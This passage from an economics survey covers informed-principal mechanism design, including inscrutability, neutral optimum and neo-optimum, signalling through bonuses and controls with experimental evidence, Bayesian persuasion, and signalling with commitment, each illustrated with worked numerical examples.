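If the principal proposes anything else, the agents can respond as they would have in the original equilibrium, so no type gains by deviating.

In the worker example, suppose high types would propose 1 unit of education for a wage of 2, and low types would propose no education for a wage of 1. Both types can instead propose the same contract, which lets the worker choose between these two options.

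Under the principle, the principal's information can still be revealed after the proposal. Balkenborg and Makris (2015), in *An Undominated Mechanism for a Class of Informed Principal Problems*, stress that types who pool when they propose the mechanism can still separate inside it. The employer accepts the contract first, then learns the worker's type when she chooses an option.

This delay can be valuable. Separate proposals can always be merged into one, but the agents may find the merged proposal acceptable only on average across types, and would reject part of it if it were proposed separately. If 90% of workers are high types, an employer can accept a flat wage of 1.9 because it breaks even on average, gaining 0.1 on each high type and losing 0.9 on each low type. It would refuse that wage from a worker it knew to be a low type.

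*Common Agency with Informed Principals* (Galperti, 2012) shows that inscrutability also fails to hold when several informed principals compete to influence the same agent.

### Private values: when concealment helps

How her private information affects the principal depends first on whether the agents care about it for its own sake. With private values, they don't. For instance, a seller may know what else she could do with a painting, while the buyer cares only about the painting and the price. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, found that in this case the principal generally does strictly better than if the agent knew her type.

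Suppose a manager offers an assistant a one-year job at fixed pay. Relative to his next-best job, the assistant values interesting work at 1 and dull work at −1. A busy manager gets 4 if the assistant does dull work all year and nothing if he does interesting work. A quiet manager gets 2 from interesting work and nothing from dull work. The two types of manager are equally likely.

If the assistant knew that the manager was busy, he would insist that at least half the work be interesting, and she would get only 2. If he doesn't know, both types of manager can propose a contract that lets the manager choose the work. The assistant expects dull and interesting work with equal probability, so he accepts. The busy manager now gets 4, and the quiet manager still gets 2. The quiet manager was already giving the assistant more than he needed to take the job, and the excess makes up for the busy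 manager giving him less. The contract has to bind him for the year, or he would quit when he discovered that his manager was busy.

Economists call the excess "slack" in the agent's constraint. Maskin and Tirole show that the principal's types behave like traders who exchange slack in a competitive market. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026) explain in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings* that these exchanges are possible when the agent has private values, because he then cares only about what the mechanism does on average across the principal's types.

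Concealment may have no value if the principal can adjust pay. Suppose the busy manager can pay the assistant 1 extra for dull work and the quiet manager can pay him 1 less for interesting work. Each manager then gets 3 even if the assistant knows her type. The two types also averaged 3 when they concealed it. They have no slack left to exchange, so secrecy could only move money from one type to the other. In Maskin and Tirole's model, too, if everyone is risk-neutral, a principal uses the same mechanism whether or not her information is public.

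In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) examine how far this irrelevance extends when players can pay each other and don't mind risk. It holds if each agent's payoff from any given outcome moves in one direction with his type. This condition is met when a seller owns the whole of a good, because a buyer who values it more always gains more from getting it. The buyer most tempted to refuse is then the one who values it least, whatever the seller's type.

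It fails when two partners each own part of a firm and one of them, the principal, proposes to the other, the agent, how to break up the partnership. The agent is most reluctant to agree if he expects to sell his share and values the firm highly, or if he expects to buy and values it little. When he doesn't know which to expect, a gain in one case can make up for a loss in the other, and the principal can ask for more. Mylovanov and Tröger show that she is then almost certain to do better than if the agent knew her valuation. In one version of her best contract, the agent pays a fee and provisionally receives the whole firm. The principal can then exercise an option to buy him out, and finally she offers to buy from him or sell to him at a price she sets.

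Different types of principal may still want different contracts, and proposing them would reveal their types. Mylovanov and Tröger prove that these settings nevertheless have an equilibrium in which every type proposes the same contract, the one that maximizes the principal's expected payoff before she learns her type.

### Common values: when it costs the principal

The buyer of a machine cares directly about its quality, just as an employer cares about a worker's productivity. In these cases of common values, bad types want to pass for good ones, and good types may have to give something up to prevent it. A high-type worker could get a wage of 2 with no education if the employer knew her type, but she has to accept less when her type is private.

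The designer can still limit her loss by proposing a contract that the other party would accept whatever it believed about her type. Myerson calls such mechanisms safe. In the worker example, the best safe contract offers a choice between (0, 1) and (1, 2), which is the least-cost separating outcome. The employer breaks even on either option, so it would accept whichever type it thinks the worker is. If it needs a reason to accept, the worker can lower both wages slightly. A low type nets 1 and a high type 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the high type would get if the employer knew her type. Grossman's full warranty is also safe, but a good seller loses nothing by offering it, because she would have offered it even to a buyer who knew the quality.

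Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, show that the equilibrium outcomes are the feasible outcomes that give every type at least as much as the best safe mechanism. Nishimura (2021), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, states the condition for this result: under some belief that doesn't rule out any type, no feasible mechanism can make one type better off than the best safe mechanism does without making another worse off. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*, gives his own conditions for characterising the equilibria and gets significantly different results.

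The worker example meets Nishimura's condition. To find its equilibria, start with the safe contract and let high types subsidise low types, as in the screening market. If the low type's wage rises by x, the high type's must fall by x(1 − p)/p for the employer to break even, and she then needs only 1 − x/p units of education. Altogether, a high type nets

1.5 + x(2p − 1)/(2p),

where x can be anything from 0 to p. At x = p nobody gets an education and everyone earns 1 + p.

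If p is below 1/2, any subsidy leaves the high type with less than 1.5, so the safe outcome is the only equilibrium. The other equilibria of the original signalling game disappear without any refinement, because a worker who doesn't like one can propose the safe contract, and the employer would accept it whatever it believed.

If p is above 1/2, the subsidy makes both types better off. For example, with p = 0.9 and x = 0.45, the low type nets 1.45 and the high type 1.7. This subsidy, the safe contract and the flat wage of 1.9 are all equilibria, so the problem of choosing between them returns.

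### Two speeches

Nishimura reports that Maskin and Tirole applied the intuitive criterion to this problem and found that only the safe outcome passes when the principal alone has private information. At p = 0.9, for example, the flat wage of 1.9 fails because only a high type would gain by asking instead for a wage of 1.99 with 0.15 units of education.

Nishimura extends the result to a seller and a buyer who both have private information. If each party's valuation is the sum of a part that depends on the seller's type and a part that depends on the buyer's, the criterion still leaves only the seller's best safe outcome, even though gains from exchanging slack between her types could give her less reason to reveal her type. This outcome is her *worst* equilibrium, and it is generally inefficient. The parties trade too little, both because the seller screens the buyer and because she has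 to show that she isn't exaggerating the good's value.

Mylovanov and Tröger object that a principal who can design the game should also be able to suggest how to play it. At p = 0.9, both types of worker prefer the flat wage to the safe contract, so it is implausible that either would settle for the safe contract just because the employer might interpret an offer of the flat wage pessimistically.

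Each view relies on a speech the worker might make with her offer. Under the intuitive criterion, she argues that only a high type could gain from the offer, as in the speech Cho and Kreps imagined. Under the alternative, she says, "I would ask for this whatever my type, so my asking tells you nothing." Nishimura doesn't try to decide which speech is more convincing.

### Neutral optimum

Myerson developed the second idea by setting out conditions that any theory of which mechanisms a principal should reject ought to meet.

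- If the theory rejects some payoffs for the principal's types, it also rejects any lower payoffs.
- It also rejects payoffs that are close enough to the rejected ones.
- If it rejects some payoffs in one problem, it still rejects them when the principal has additional options.
- It never rejects a safe mechanism that is undominated, meaning that no feasible mechanism makes some type better off and none worse off.

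A mechanism is a neutral optimum if no theory of this kind rules it out. Myerson proved that a neutral optimum exists when there are finitely many types and outcomes, and that every neutral optimum is an equilibrium. No other feasible mechanism is strictly better for all the principal's types, and when the types prefer different mechanisms, a neutral optimum is meant to be a fair compromise between them.

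Neutral optima are hard to compute, so few economists have used them. Balkenborg and Makris found an easier way to compute them in a class of common-value problems, using what they call the assured allocation. It guarantees each type what it could get if there were no types more productive than it, given the same guarantee to all less productive types. With two types of worker, the low type must get at least 1, which she could get if there were no high types. The high type then gets as much as this guarantee allows. By the formula above, that is 1.5 if p is below 1/2, and 1 + p if it is higher.

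With two types, the assured allocation is the only neutral optimum. It changes continuously with the prior, so the high type's payoff approaches 2 as low types become very rare. The safe outcome gives her 1.5 however rare they are. For three or more types, Balkenborg and Makris give an example in which the assured allocation is not a neutral optimum, because several types share an option and a mechanism with random outcomes would be better.

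### Neo-optimum

Mylovanov and Tröger's neo-optimum applies more widely and avoids comparisons between different problems. It starts from Farrell's idea of a neologism. Take any list of payoffs, one for each type of principal. A neologism against that list is a proposal, together with a belief about who made it, such that

- the proposal is feasible under that belief and at least one type gains from it;
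- the belief gives no weight to types that would lose from it;
- types that gain keep their prior odds relative to one another, while types that neither gain nor lose may get less weight.

In the worker example, when p is above 1/2, there is a neologism against every feasible mechanism, so requiring that there be none would leave no solution. Likewise, no equilibrium in that case passes Grossman and Perry's similar test. Other theorists responded by restricting which neologisms count. Mylovanov and Tröger count all neologisms, but they also consider payoffs that no mechanism could deliver.

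The definition of a neo-optimum starts with every list of payoffs, feasible or not, against which there is no neologism, and adds the limits of such lists. A feasible mechanism is a neo-optimum if it gives every type at least as much as some list in this collection.

Take the payoffs 1.7 for the low type and 1.91 for the high type, again with p = 0.9. They aren't feasible, because the most that a high type can get at the prior is 1.9. There is also no neologism against them:

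- A proposal that benefited both types would have to give the high type more than 1.91 at the prior, which is impossible.
- A proposal meant only for high types would have to net the low type at most 1.7, or she would copy it. Even an employer certain of facing a high type could then give her at most 1.85.
- A proposal that benefited only low types would identify them, and they could get at most 1.

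The same is true if we replace 1.91 with 1.901, 1.9001 and so on, so 1.7 and 1.9 are a limit of such payoffs. The flat wage gives both types at least that much, so it is a neo-optimum. The safe contract is not a neo-optimum, because it gives the types 1 and 1.5, and the flat wage is a neologism against those payoffs and would still be one if both were slightly higher.

In general, the high type gets the larger of 1.5 and 1 + p, as in the neutral optimum. Undefeated equilibrium makes the same prediction when workers choose only their education. The table gives the payoffs of the low and high types, in that order.

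| Solution | p = 0.4 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer knows the worker's type | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Intuitive criterion | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Neo-optimum and neutral optimum | 1 and 1.5 | 1.9 and 1.9 |
| Highest average payoff that is feasible | 1.4 and 1.4 | 1.9 and 1.9 |

The intuitive criterion gives a different answer at p = 0.9 because it takes the low type's 1.9 as fixed, the assumption Stiglitz objected to. Under neo-optimum, the 0.15-unit offer would still upset the flat wage, but this doesn't rule out the flat wage when every feasible alternative would also be upset by some proposal.

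Neo-optimum can select a contract even when another has a higher average payoff. At p = 0.4, it selects the safe contract, which averages 1.2, over the flat wage, which averages 1.4. In defence of this, Mylovanov and Tröger point out that averages depend on the scale used for each type's payoff. Multiplying the high type's payoffs by ten doesn't change her choices, but it gives the safe contract the higher average, 6.6 against 6.44. Neo-optimum selects the same contract on either scale. The flat wage isn't an equilibrium at p = 0.4 anyway, since high types would propose the safe contract instead.

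With private values, the solutions agree more closely. Maskin and Tirole proposed their own solution in 1990, based on the exchange of slack, and for decades nobody knew how it related to Myerson's. In their 2026 paper, Mylovanov and Tröger use neo-optimum to prove that every neutral optimum satisfies a generalised version of Maskin and Tirole's solution. The two solutions coincide whenever the generalised version gives a single answer. If the players can also pay one another and are risk-neutral, every neutral optimum gives the principal the highest possible average payoff, so she loses nothing by learning her type before she proposes the contract.

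## What do rewards and controls reveal about the principal?

A parent who offers a child money to read a book may make the child suspect that the book is dull. The parent is an informed principal, so the offer affects the child through both the money and what it suggests about the book. Psychologists had long reported that rewards can discourage people. In a classic experiment, Edward Deci paid some students to solve puzzles, and they later played with the puzzles less in their free time than unpaid students did. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, showed that such an effect can arise even among people who respond to money in the ordinary way and draw sensible conclusions from the offers they receive.

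### Bonuses as bad news

In their main model, the principal knows how unpleasant a task is and the agent doesn't.

1. The principal learns c, the cost to the agent of doing the task.
2. She offers a bonus b, which she will pay if the task succeeds.
3. The agent sees b and forms his own impression σ of the task, perhaps from friends or from the first hour of work. Good impressions are more likely when c is low.
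4. He decides whether to do the task. If he does, it succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V + b to him and W − b to her.

If the agent knew c, he would work whenever θ(V + b) ≥ c, and a larger bonus could only encourage him. Since he doesn't, he works if

θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | σ, b],

where the right side is the cost he expects, given his impression and the bonus. He therefore works only if his impression is good enough.

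Bénabou and Tirole prove that principals with harder tasks offer bonuses at least as large as those with easier ones. Cutting the bonus saves a principal the same amount on each success, however hard the task is. But she loses agents whose impressions of the task are only moderately good, and these make up a larger share of her willing agents when the task is hard. So a principal with a hard task has more reason to pay the larger bonus, and the agent is right to take a larger bonus as bad news about the task.

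An experiment by Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015), in *Bad News*, uses a simple version of the model. A task costs the agent 15 if it is easy and 45 if it is hard, with equal probability. If he works, he and the principal each gain 30. She can offer a bonus of 20 or nothing, and his impression is right 75% of the time. With the bonus he works whatever he believes, because 50 is more than 45, and she keeps 10. Suvorov (2019), in *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation*, gives the only equilibrium that passes the D1 refinement:

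- A principal with an easy task never offers the bonus. One with a hard task offers it two thirds of the time.
- An agent without a bonus works if his impression is good. If it is bad, he works one time in nine.

A principal with a hard task who offers no bonus finds a willing agent with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/9) = 1/3. Her expected payoff is 10, the same as with the bonus. If the task is easy, the probability is 7/9 and her expected payoff is about 23. Offering no bonus is the costly signal in this game. It saves money if the agent works but risks losing him, especially if the task is hard.

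### Why the agent needs his own impression

Now suppose the agent has no impression of the task. His response then depends only on the bonus, and the principal's payoff depends only on that response and what she pays. A principal with a hard task would therefore rank the two offers the same way as one with an easy task. If only hard tasks came with a bonus, an agent who got no bonus would conclude that his task was easy and work without one. Principals with hard tasks would then stop offering the bonus, so it could not reveal anything.

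A principal who knows the task is hard avoids this imitation because she can't control the agent's impression of the task. She expects his impression to be bad already, and worries that he won't work without extra pay. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect.

An offer can reveal what the principal knows without relying on the agent's impression if her knowledge affects her own payoff from the offer. Suppose she knows the agent's ability. The task costs him 20 and success is worth 30 to him. An able agent always succeeds and needs no bonus, while a less able one succeeds half the time and needs a bonus of 10 for success. A principal with an able agent can show her confidence by paying him 5 up front and no bonus. With a less able agent, the up-front payment would cost her as much as the bonus does on average, so she gains nothing by copying that offer.

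### When a bonus backfires

Let ĉ be the cost the agent expects and e his effort. The effect of a slightly larger bonus on effort is

de/db = ∂e/∂b + (∂e/∂ĉ)(dĉ/db).

The first term is the direct effect, which is positive. The second is the effect through beliefs, which is negative if a larger bonus makes the task seem harder. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the second term outweighs the first, making the task less attractive, if a larger bonus raises the expected cost by more than θ times the increase in the bonus.

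In the numerical example, an agent with a good impression and no bonus expects a cost of 18 and a gain of 12. The bonus of 20 reveals that the cost is 45, so his gain falls to 5, but he still works. If he took a bonus of 14 as proof that the task was hard, he would refuse a job that he would have done without a bonus.

But a principal who understood this would not offer 14. Among the bonuses that principals offer in equilibrium, a larger one always makes the agent more likely to do the task, since otherwise no one would pay it. The harm comes afterwards, when an agent who has learned that the task costs him 45 won't do it again without a bonus and may avoid similar tasks. Threats can have the same effect. A teenager may infer from a strict ban that smoking is enjoyable, and smoke wherever his parents can't catch him.

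Whether a reward is good or bad news for the agent depends on when the principal is most inclined to pay. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of an employee who gets performance pay when he is promoted to head a new division. He can take the new pay scheme as a sign of confidence, because his employer would not have given the job to someone she doubted. A reward the principal never promised can also be good news, because it may show the agent that he did better than he thought.

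### News about other people

An incentive can also reveal what the principal thinks of people. Dirk Sliwka's 2007 model includes conformists, who behave fairly only if they believe that enough others do. If an employer who knows her workforce well ties pay to results, a newcomer may conclude that many of his colleagues would otherwise shirk. If he is a conformist, he may then shirk too. A fixed wage suggests that the employer trusts her staff.

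In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, an agent works partly to earn the principal's good opinion, which matters more to him if he respects her. Strict controls or payments can lower his respect by changing what he believes about her character, so he cares less about impressing her.

### Required minimums

An incentive can reveal what a person knows or thinks only if that person chose it. Experimenters can therefore look for a belief effect by comparing responses to an incentive when a participant chooses it and when the experimenter imposes it.

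In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, an agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received twice what he gave. Before he decided, she could either set a small minimum or let him choose freely. When the minimum she could set was 5, agents gave an average of 12.2 if she set it and 25.1 if she didn't. When it was 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. The minimum made the most selfish agents give more, but others cut their gifts by more in total. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when a principal chose it, so the restriction alone did not explain the drop.

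However, these principals had no private information about the agent or the task, so their choice could reveal only their own character or expectations. An agent might also resent being controlled by the principal without learning anything about her. The comparison with an imposed minimum can't separate these explanations, because a principal is responsible only for a minimum she chose.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) reports three repetitions of the experiment with 364 students. The results largely conflicted with the original, and most of the hidden costs were small. A later paper by the same team added a fourth repetition. It confirmed that control makes some agents give less, but found that this usually didn't cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

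### Sanctions chosen by someone who knows

In *Sanctions that Signal* (2011), Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele studied a sanction chosen by a participant with relevant information. Two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts minus 0.85 times their own, so a player gained from high effort only if the partner also chose it. A third player earned a quarter of the lower effort. After the first round, only the third player learned what the other two had chosen.

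The second round sometimes included a sanction of half a point for every point a player's effort fell below 170. This reduced the net cost of each extra point of effort from 0.85 to 0.35. The experimenters imposed the sanction in some sessions, and in others the third player could introduce it at a cost of 4.

Suppose players expect the third player to introduce the sanction if either effort was low. A player who made little effort learns nothing from the sanction, since his own low effort may have caused it. A player who made a high effort learns that his partner didn't, and has less reason to try hard again.

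The results from 243 participants largely fit this account. Players with low first-round efforts responded similarly to chosen and imposed sanctions. But players whose first-round efforts were between 135 and 165 raised them less when the third player had chosen the sanction. In a random pair of these players, one from each condition, the player with the imposed sanction was more likely to have made the larger increase, by an estimated 66 percentage points.

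For these players, Galbiati and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of a chosen sanction from that of no sanction. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The published version, *Sanctions that signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2013), concludes more cautiously that the negative signal significantly reduces the sanction's effect.

The third players' choices contained almost no information about effort. The lower effort averaged 135 in the groups they sanctioned and 138 in the groups they didn't. Players still seem to have inferred what a sensible third player would have been reacting to. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, players' beliefs would have to match what third players did, but players faced the decision only once and had no chance to learn.

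Galbiati and colleagues think it unlikely that the players were simply annoyed with the third player. The sanction cost low-effort players the most, but they were not the ones who responded badly to the third player's choice. Only 2 of 58 sanctioned players switched to an effort below the lowest they expected from their partner, as someone bent on retaliation might. High-effort players also became less optimistic about their partners than they did under imposed sanctions, although the evidence for this was weaker.

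### Informed and uninformed principals

The experiment by Bremzen and colleagues deals with resentment more directly. The principal chose the bonus in every round but knew the cost of the task in only some. The agent also had a project of his own with the same cost, which earned no bonus and did not benefit the principal. An agent who resented a bonus therefore could not punish her by neglecting that project. If he worked less on it after a bonus, he had probably concluded that the cost was high.

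Suvorov, one of the experimenters, reports that 156 students in Moscow played 20 rounds with informed principals and 12 with uninformed ones. Informed principals offered the bonus for 80% of hard tasks and 32% of easy ones. In equilibrium, they would have offered it for 67% of hard tasks and no easy ones. The bonus increased effort on the joint project. On the agent's own project, it reduced the probability of effort by an estimated 23 percentage points when the principal was informed, and had no significant effect when she wasn't.

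Agents seem to have learned what a bonus meant. In sessions that also measured social preferences, the drop on the agent's own project grew from 6 points (not statistically significant) in the first ten rounds with informed principals to 34 points in the last ten. Participants saw the true cost after every round, so they had the experience that players in the sanctions experiment lacked.

A dislike of being controlled can't easily explain why the bonus reduced effort only when the principal was informed. But the experimenters told agents that the principal knew the cost, which made it easier to infer the cost from the bonus than it often is outside the laboratory. The experiment also doesn't show that bad news explains Deci's result. In studies like his, the experimenter hands out the rewards and has no obvious reason to care whether the subject works. Payment may instead draw people's attention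 from the activity to the reward.

### Bonuses at a software company

The explanations are harder to separate in field experiments. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine. The fine may have revealed something about the centres or other parents, or it may have turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. In *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments* (Deversi and Spantig, 2026), a cash bonus for attendance at work backfired. Survey answers suggested that the bonus had made employees less uncomfortable about being absent, but had not changed their view of how often others were absent.

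Deversi and Spantig tested for signalling with 47 managers and 401 employees of a large software company. Employees played in groups of three, and each could contribute up to 10 tokens to a shared account, which multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided them equally. Their manager earned half a token for each token contributed. She could also spend 5 tokens to give the largest contributor a 3-token bonus. She would profit from this only if it raised contributions by more than 10 tokens, so offering the bonus made financial sense only if she expected the group to contribute fewer than 20 of its 30 tokens without it.

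Some managers first learned how much employees in an earlier study had contributed. Their own employees knew that the managers had this information, but not what it was. If managers cared only about their own earnings, a bonus from an informed manager would suggest that contributions had been low.

Employees didn't interpret the bonus that way. On average, they expected colleagues to contribute 7.5 tokens with the bonus and 5.2 without it, and whether the manager was informed made no significant difference. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect of about 30% of a standard deviation. Employees thought managers who expected high contributions were *more* likely to offer the bonus, apparently as a reward for cooperation.

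They were right not to treat managers as maximising their own earnings. Only 8 of the 47 managers held beliefs under which the bonus would pay for itself, yet 91% of uninformed managers and 75% of informed ones offered it. Deversi and Spantig therefore don't regard their result as a strong test against negative signalling. In a separate survey of employees elsewhere in the country, respondents were more likely to see a bonus as a reward when they read about a cooperative workplace.

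## What if the sender commits to a rule before learning its type?

If a manager already knows how little her employees contribute, offering a bonus will make them wonder why. If she commits to a bonus policy before learning how much they contribute, the policy reveals nothing about them. Her later payments can still reveal what she learned, because employees who know the policy can work out what would have led her to pay.

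This changes the timing of the signalling game.

1. The sender publicly fixes a rule σ(s | t), which gives the probability of each signal s for each type t.
2. Chance draws the type, and the sender learns it.
3. The sender follows the rule, even if it would now prefer another signal.
4. The receiver, who knows the rule, sees the signal and responds.

A sender that commits before learning its type needs a rule that is best on average across its possible types, whereas in the standard game each type must want to send its own signal. Off-path beliefs, which are what the receiver would infer from a signal that no type is expected to send, stop mattering because the sender can't send a signal that the rule excludes.

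Suppose the worker commits to a rule about education before she learns her productivity. Employers pay 1 + μ, and by Bayes' rule their belief μ that she is a high type equals p on average. Her expected wage is therefore 1 + p under every rule, so education would cost her money without raising it. She commits to getting none and expects 1 + p, the same as under a ban on signalling. In the least-cost separating outcome she would expect 1 + p/2, and the difference, p/2, is the expected cost of signalling. With p = 0.4, she expects 1.4 with commitment and 1.2 without it. But if she turns out to be a high type, she will want to break the rule and get enough education to stand out, so the rule must be binding.

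Commitment also lets the worker reveal her type with very little education when that information is useful. Suppose again that there is a special job in which a high type would produce 2.5 and a low type would do badly. The worker can commit to getting a token amount of education if she is a high type and none if she is a low type. Employers can trust this signal because the rule prevents a low type from copying it. With p = 0.4, her expected payoff is almost 1.6. Without commitment, separation would take 1.5 units of education, and her expected payoff would be only 1.3.

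### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a committed sender whose signals cost nothing and matter only for what they reveal. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Before any investigation, the chance of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and he must by law report the full result.

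With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but convicting is still a best response to its result. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she makes 30 mistakes, as many as if she had acquitted everyone.

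To find the best rule in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow work with the receiver's beliefs. These must average to the prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Any set of beliefs with the right average can also come from some rule. If signal s is to occur with probability τ(s) and lead to the belief μ(t | s), the rule is

σ(s | t) = μ(t | s) τ(s) / p(t).

For an innocent defendant and an incriminating result, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

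The sender's best payoff can be found from a graph of its payoff against the receiver's belief. If a rule leads to two possible beliefs, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The best payoff is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Constructing this curve is called concavification. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so the concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the share of defendants the judge convicts.

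The sender should reveal nothing if the payoff graph is concave and everything if it is convex. The graph of the worker's expected wage is a straight line, so information alone neither helps nor hurts her.

The prosecutor doesn't have to worry about how the judge will interpret a result, because his choice of investigation determines what it means. Unlike cheap talk, this game has no babbling equilibrium. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender gains at least as much from persuasion as he could in any other communication game with the same preferences, so their model gives an upper limit on that gain even where commitment is unrealistic.

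They defend the assumption with several examples. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the rest. Schools can adopt a coarse grading policy. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. The prosecutor needs more than a duty to disclose, though, because he also has to control what evidence exists, and an unexpected witness could undo his design.

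### When the signal is also an action

Education, unlike a test result, affects the sender directly. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) allows for such effects by letting the sender in an ordinary signalling game commit to its strategy. In the paper's main example, an organisation decides whether to dismiss or remedy grievances. Donors and advertisers see the decision, but confidentiality rules prevent the organisation from telling them anything else about the case.

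Suppose 60% of grievances are invalid. Dismissing a grievance is worth 1 to the organisation and remedying it is worth 0. After a dismissal, outsiders retaliate unless they think the grievance was at least 80% likely to be invalid, and retaliation lowers the organisation's payoff by 0.6. Without commitment, the organisation dismisses every grievance, because a dismissal is worth 0.4 even with retaliation. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from a dismissal and always retaliate, so the organisation's payoff is 0.4.

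With commitment, the organisation can promise to remedy some valid grievances. Out of 100 grievances, it dismisses the 60 invalid ones and 15 of the 40 valid ones. A dismissed grievance is then invalid with probability 60/75 = 0.8, which is just enough to prevent retaliation. The organisation remedies the other 25 and gets an average payoff of 0.75. The promise must be binding, because once outsiders trust the procedure, the organisation would rather dismiss those 25 as well.

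If a share m of grievances is invalid, with m below 0.8, this approach earns m/0.8. Dismissing every grievance and accepting the retaliation earns 0.4, so this approach is better only if m exceeds 0.32. When m is lower than that, more than 68% of grievances are valid and the organisation would have to remedy too many, so it dismisses them all.

Ordinary concavification would give the wrong answer here. The organisation has two payoff graphs, one for dismissals and one for remedies, and outsiders can hold only one belief after each decision, so the line has to connect a point on one graph to a point on the other. Concavification would also allow a line between two points on the dismissal graph, which would require outsiders to distinguish between dismissals. They could do so if the organisation were also free to publish findings about each case. It would then dismiss every grievance and publish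 findings that left outsiders either certain that the grievance was valid or 80% sure that it was invalid.

| What the organisation can commit to | Valid grievances remedied, out of 40 | Retaliation | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Always | 0.40 |
| Its decisions | 25 | Never | 0.75 |
| Its decisions and published findings | 0 | 25% of cases | 0.85 |

Confidentiality therefore helps people with valid grievances, because the organisation can appease outsiders only by remedying some of those grievances. In this example, the organisation could also reach 0.85 by committing to the findings alone, since it wants to dismiss every grievance anyway.

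Commitment can even lead types to choose the opposite of what they like. In Boleslavsky and Shadmehr's version of the beer-quiche game, only the wimp minds a duel. Suppose a duel lowers his payoff by 2, each type gains 1 from its favourite breakfast, and the receiver duels anyone he thinks is less than 25% likely to be surly. Of 100 men, 20 are surly. Under the best rule, all the surly men and 60 of the wimps eat quiche. A quiche eater is then 25% likely to be surly, so the receiver leaves him alone. The other 20 wimps drink beer and fight. Most of the men who escape a duel are wimps, so giving this group the breakfast that wimps prefer raises the average payoff. That average is 0.2, compared with −0.6 without commitment, when surly men always drink beer.

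A similar reversal can occur in financial ratings. Suppose 20% of assets are good, and a fifth of investors naively buy anything rated high. The other investors know the analyst's rule and invest a share μ² of their money in an asset that is good with probability μ. The analyst wants to maximise investment but pays 0.04 for each bad asset it rates high. With honest ratings, average investment is 0.2. If the analyst instead rates bad assets high and good ones low, naive investors buy the bad assets and the others buy the good ones. Average investment rises to 0.32, or 0.288 after the analyst's costs.

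Boleslavsky and Shadmehr relate this to a 2007 study by Gus De Franco, Hai Lu and Florin Vasvari of analysts whose public advice was more favourable than their private views. Institutions sold the highly rated assets while individuals bought them. Without commitment, a high rating is not bad news in any equilibrium that passes D1. But the institutions may have had better information, so the trades are only weak evidence that analysts followed such a rule.

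### Schools as designers

A worker can rarely commit to a rule before she knows her ability, but a school can commit to what it will report about its students. Camboni and colleagues add schools to Spence's model. Each school publicly sets a fee and a monitoring policy, which determines what its transcripts reveal about effort. Students know their types when they choose a school and decide how hard to work. Employers hire only graduates and see each one's school and transcript.

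With the worker example's numbers and p = 0.4, a single school charges 1.4 and gives everyone the same transcript. All students enrol and make no effort, and employers pay them 1.4. The total surplus is the same as when the worker could commit, but the school takes all of it. The school has no reason to reveal effort, since students would pay less to attend if they had to work hard.

Competition between schools changes this, because if they were all free and gave everyone the same transcript, a rival could charge a small fee, certify effort and attract only the high types, as a rival employer can with a contract. In the equilibrium that Camboni and colleagues consider most robust, schools are free and certify 1 unit of work, which is the least-cost separating outcome. This outcome is an equilibrium for every p because schools, unlike employers who compete with contracts, can't undo the separation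 by promising everyone a flat wage.

A limit on fees can reverse the ranking of monopoly and competition. Suppose a low type would lose an employer 1 instead of producing 1, so that only the 40 high types out of 100 students should work. Without a limit, a single school keeps low types away by charging a fee of 2. If it can charge only 1, it also admits 20 low types. Graduates then produce an average of (80 − 20)/60 = 1, just enough to cover the fee. The total surplus is 60. Competing schools would keep low types out by requiring 2 units of work, which would cost each high type 1 and leave a surplus of 40. If the limit on fees were below 0.5, the single school would admit so many low types that competition would leave a larger surplus.

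### If the designer already knows

In *Informed Information Design*, Skreta and Koessler (2022) still require the sender to follow its rule, but let it choose the rule after learning its type. The choice may then reveal information about the type, unless every type chooses the same rule. Skreta and Koessler reject a rule if there is another rule, and a belief about which types would switch to it, such that every type possible under that belief would gain by switching. At least one rule always passes this test, and every rule that passes is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium outcome.

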